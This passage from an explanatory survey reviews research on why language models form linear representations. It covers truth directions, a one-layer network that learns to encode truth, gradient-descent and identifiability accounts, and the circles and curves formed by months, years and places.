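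The definition fits truth poorly because it needs pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no specific word pairs correspond to truthfulness. The definition also covers only the final activation, but most of the directions in earlier sections came from middle layers.

### Which representations count as the same

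Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in what changes to the activations count as mere redescription. The more changes a claim allows, the fewer quantities it can refer to:

| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve | A claim that needs this |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, subspaces and their dimensions | A linear formula can read truth |
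| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shifts | Angles as well | Two truth directions are nearly at right angles |
| Rotation, reflection and shifts | Lengths as well | A push of a certain length reverses the answer |

If we apply an invertible linear map to a model's activations and adjust the probes to match, their scores stay the same, but the ordinary angle between the probes can change. This helps to explain why Ying and colleagues' truth probes could transfer well despite being nearly at right angles.

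The model's design also limits which claims about angles make sense. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. In standard attention, an invertible matrix applied to all the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys, leaving the model's output the same. The angle between two queries can therefore change with how the weights are written, even when what the model computes does not. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

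Yao and colleagues propose a rule for stating claims, not a theory of what networks learn, so no experiment on a network could refute it directly. But researchers can use it to check individual findings. If changing the weights alters a reported number but leaves every output the same, that number isn't a property of the function the model computes.

### A one-layer network that learns truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether a text has been truthful so far can therefore predict the rest better.

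One test of whether falsehoods cluster used 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certain not to have happened, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as real, not whether a statement is true. "The strike was called off" is a true statement about an event that didn't happen, so the clustering is only indirect evidence about false statements.

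Their toy data consist of four-token sequences such as "France Paris Italy Rome", with two subjects and an attribute for each. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies lowers the average error in predicting the last token by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

With logarithms in base 2, this is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

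The simplest version of the network has a single attention layer, which transforms each token with a learned matrix, averages the results and adds them to the current activation. A normalisation step then divides the activation by its length. Each token has an entry of its own in the activation and another for its score as the next token, and each position in the sequence also has an entry. The matrix ends up making these contributions, if all its coefficients are set to 1 and its contributions from positions are ignored:

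- "France" subtracts 1 from the entry for France and adds 1 to the score for Paris.
- "Paris" adds 1 to the entry for France and subtracts 1 from the score for Paris.
- "Rome" adds 1 to the entry for Italy and subtracts 1 from the score for Rome.

The contributions of "France" and "Paris" cancel, but those of "France" and "Rome" don't. The activation at the second token also contains that token's own entry and its position entry, both equal to 1:

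| Sequence | Left over after averaging | Squared length | Position entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | Nothing | 2 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| France Rome | Four entries of ½ or −½ | 3 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

After normalisation, a linear probe can read truth from the position entry alone. Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true sequences from false ones, because the activation is a sum of separate contributions from tokens and positions. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" together contain the same tokens as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so any linear probe gives the two true sequences the same total score as the two false ones and can't score both true ones above both false ones.

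The network also uses this difference. Before normalisation, the activation at the next subject is shorter after a true first pair than after a false one, so dividing by its length gives larger scores and a more confident prediction of the memorised answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a fuller version, which also learned its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects with 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, around the time the network became less confident in the memorised answer after a false pair. As the theory predicts, a probe could read truth only after normalisation.

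In the simplest version, the truth direction emerges even if every training sequence is true. This prediction failed in the fuller version, where the direction emerged with 99.9% true sequences but not with 100%. The researchers suggest that without false sequences, attention learns to ignore the first pair.

### From the toy network to pretrained models

Larger networks, with 2 to 9 layers, went through the same two phases when trained on sentences about real facts. The researchers trained them on one relation at a time, such as where people work, using pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false.

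In Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary training, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely again. This fits the theory, but a model that only continues the pattern in its context would also give the correct ending a lower probability after false sentences.

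The researchers also tested checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B. They measured how often it completed facts correctly and how well a linear probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

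The probe improved as the model memorised facts, not afterwards. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of new facts in ordinary training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth became readable gradually over many layers. So the toy network shows one way a truth direction can arise, but probably not how it arises in Pythia.

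The strongest test of the claim about co-occurrence has not yet been done. It would train a network on data in which the truth of one statement is independent of the truth of the next. If the network still learned a truth direction, co-occurrence would not be necessary. The synthetic experiments all assume that the two truth values match perfectly. The result for the simplest network requires no false sequences, which suggests that a truth direction might sometimes be a by-product of memorising facts.

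The toy network also leaves out most of what makes truth directions puzzling. It has only one relation, so it can't show whether a direction for capitals would transfer to birthplaces. It also has no negation or logical links between facts, and a "true" attribute in its data is just the one that most often follows its subject. The mechanism detects whether an attribute matches the memorised one, so it would presumably still register a match in "Paris is not in France". Probes pick up a similar signal in early layers, before "not" has affected the model's representation.

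### Next-word prediction and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account, in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine each next word. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

One of their arguments assumes that the odds of female to male are the same whatever else the word expresses. If f is the activation for any text that leaves gender open, and g gives the word vectors, then

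f·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f·(g(duchess) − g(duke))

because both sides equal the same log odds. If this holds for all such texts, the two steps must be identical within the space that those activations span. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they often aren't. For example, the odds of a female word probably differ between nurses and soldiers.

Their other argument relies on gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments that reduce its error. Some texts determine the gender of the next word, so the probability of a word of the wrong gender should be 0. The model can approach 0 but never reach it, because that would require an infinite difference in scores. Training therefore keeps lengthening the step from "king" to "queen" along the direction that best separates texts that require a female word from those that require a male one.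 The same texts push the step from "duke" to "duchess" in the same direction. As both steps grow, their different initial values matter less, and the cosine between them approaches 1.

Jiang and colleagues prove that linear directions arise in a simplified part of the training problem. They also prove that the directions for activations and words line up if the vectors start at right angles and equal in length. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the dependencies between concepts were random.

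Directions for different concepts also tended to be nearly at right angles in the simulations. This would help to explain why ordinary angles are often informative in practice, even though the model's outputs don't determine them. The training method may favour some angles over others.

The theory predicts that the directions for activations and words match in real models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average difference in activations between French and Spanish versions of the same passages lined up better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, though much less closely than in the simulations. A yes-or-no concept would count against the theory if a model predicted it well but its activation differences pointed in different directions. The thing-to-part contrast is a possible counterexample, although it may combine many different relations. Like Park and colleagues' definition,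 the theorems concern the model's last step, so they don't directly predict a truth direction in a middle layer.

### What next-word prediction can identify

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask how much a model's predictions reveal about its activations. For any two words y₁ and y₀,

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₀ | x)

If the vocabulary is varied enough that the differences between word vectors span the whole space, the probabilities determine the activation f(x). So suppose two models make identical predictions and their activations have the same number of dimensions. If the vector differences for the same words span both spaces, a linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's.

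Liu and colleagues then assume that hidden concepts generate both the text and the next word, and they prove that

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

The square brackets contain a list of the log probabilities, given the text, of each possible combination of concept values, c. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The formula is exact if the text and the next word together always reveal the concepts. Otherwise, it requires further assumptions, for example that different next words imply only slightly different probabilities for the concepts.

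If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept, the formula implies that their activations differ along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why both probes and steering work. But the activation linearly represents the probability of a concept given the text. For truth, this would be something like the probability that the text is truthful, and the activation would represent it only to the extent that it affects the next word.

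The theorem also doesn't guarantee that we can read every concept with a linear formula. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, twice the number of entries in a LLaMA-2-7B activation. The matrix A must discard some of the list unless the concepts are related in ways that simplify it.

To test this, Liu and colleagues compared the direction of each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts with the weights of a classifier for that concept. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction and not with the others. This is weak support because the directions and classifiers came from the same word pairs, which makes a match likely anyway.

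A harder test would compare two models that make nearly the same predictions. If no linear map related their final activations, the theory's assumptions would be wrong for those models. Sadeghi and Becker successfully used linear maps to move probes between models, which is encouraging, but their models differed in many ways and they didn't set out to test this theory.

### Calendars and timelines from word statistics

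These accounts mainly explain yes-or-no contrasts, but months, years and places have many values and often lie on curves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, traces the curves to how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is roughly

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. It is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models choose vectors so that the product of any two is close to this quantity.

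Karkada and colleagues assume that for months, years or places, the quantity depends only on how far apart the two are. January and March should then score the same as June and August. They prove that the vectors must in that case trace waves. Suppose that each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors have exactly those products:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
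|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

The first entry is always the same, and the other two place the seasons around a circle in the right order.

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Its strongest component rises from one end of the period to the other, which is why a linear probe can read the year. The next component is U-shaped, like the curve in the earlier five-year example, and weaker components add finer ripples. A probe can approximate a straight line more closely by combining more components. In theory, doubling the number of components roughly halves the squared error for a timeline, while halving the error for a map takes about four times as many components. The researchers confirmed the rate for timelines on word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

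The predicted circle of months and curve of years also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a full language model. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years had kinks at the two world wars. This fits the theory, because articles about the wars are exceptions to the rule that only the distance between years matters.

In the most informative test, the researchers altered the Wikipedia statistics so that months appeared near each other only as often as chance would predict. The months still formed a circle in the right order, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory, that the circle comes only from how often months appear together. The researchers attribute this result to the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", so it carries information about where both months belong in the year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough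 to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This test used word vectors, and the proofs cover only word-embedding models. For full language models, the evidence is that the shapes look alike. A stronger test would train a language model on text in which explicit statements conflict with the word statistics. For example, the text could state that two invented towns are neighbours but otherwise mention each one only alongside words from a different region. If the model placed the towns close together, simple co-occurrence would not explain its map.

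### Whether word statistics give a map of the world

Word statistics probably contain a rough map. Karkada and colleagues calculated the main patterns that representations of the 48 contiguous US states should show if they depended only on the distances between states. They found similar patterns in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. The match is only approximate, and the researchers chose the two constants in their formula by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which tracked whether a state's name had two tokens. Barenholtz's results with static word vectors suggest that word statistics also contain a rough map of the whole world.

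If only distance affects how often places appear together, even perfect counts cannot distinguish north from south or east from west, because distances are the same on a map and on its mirror image. A probe's labels supply the orientation and the units. A language model could also learn the orientation from sentences such as "Norway is north of Denmark", but that would require more than counting which words appear together.

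The assumption that only distance matters is also less plausible for the world than for one country. Portugal is probably mentioned alongside Brazil more often than alongside Algeria, which is much closer, because Portugal and Brazil share a language and a history. Such links would distort a map as the wars distort the timeline.

Researchers could also use the theory to test whether curvature explains why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents he left out. They would calculate the curves from word counts for the whole world and check whether the curves predict where a probe will wrongly place the missing continent.
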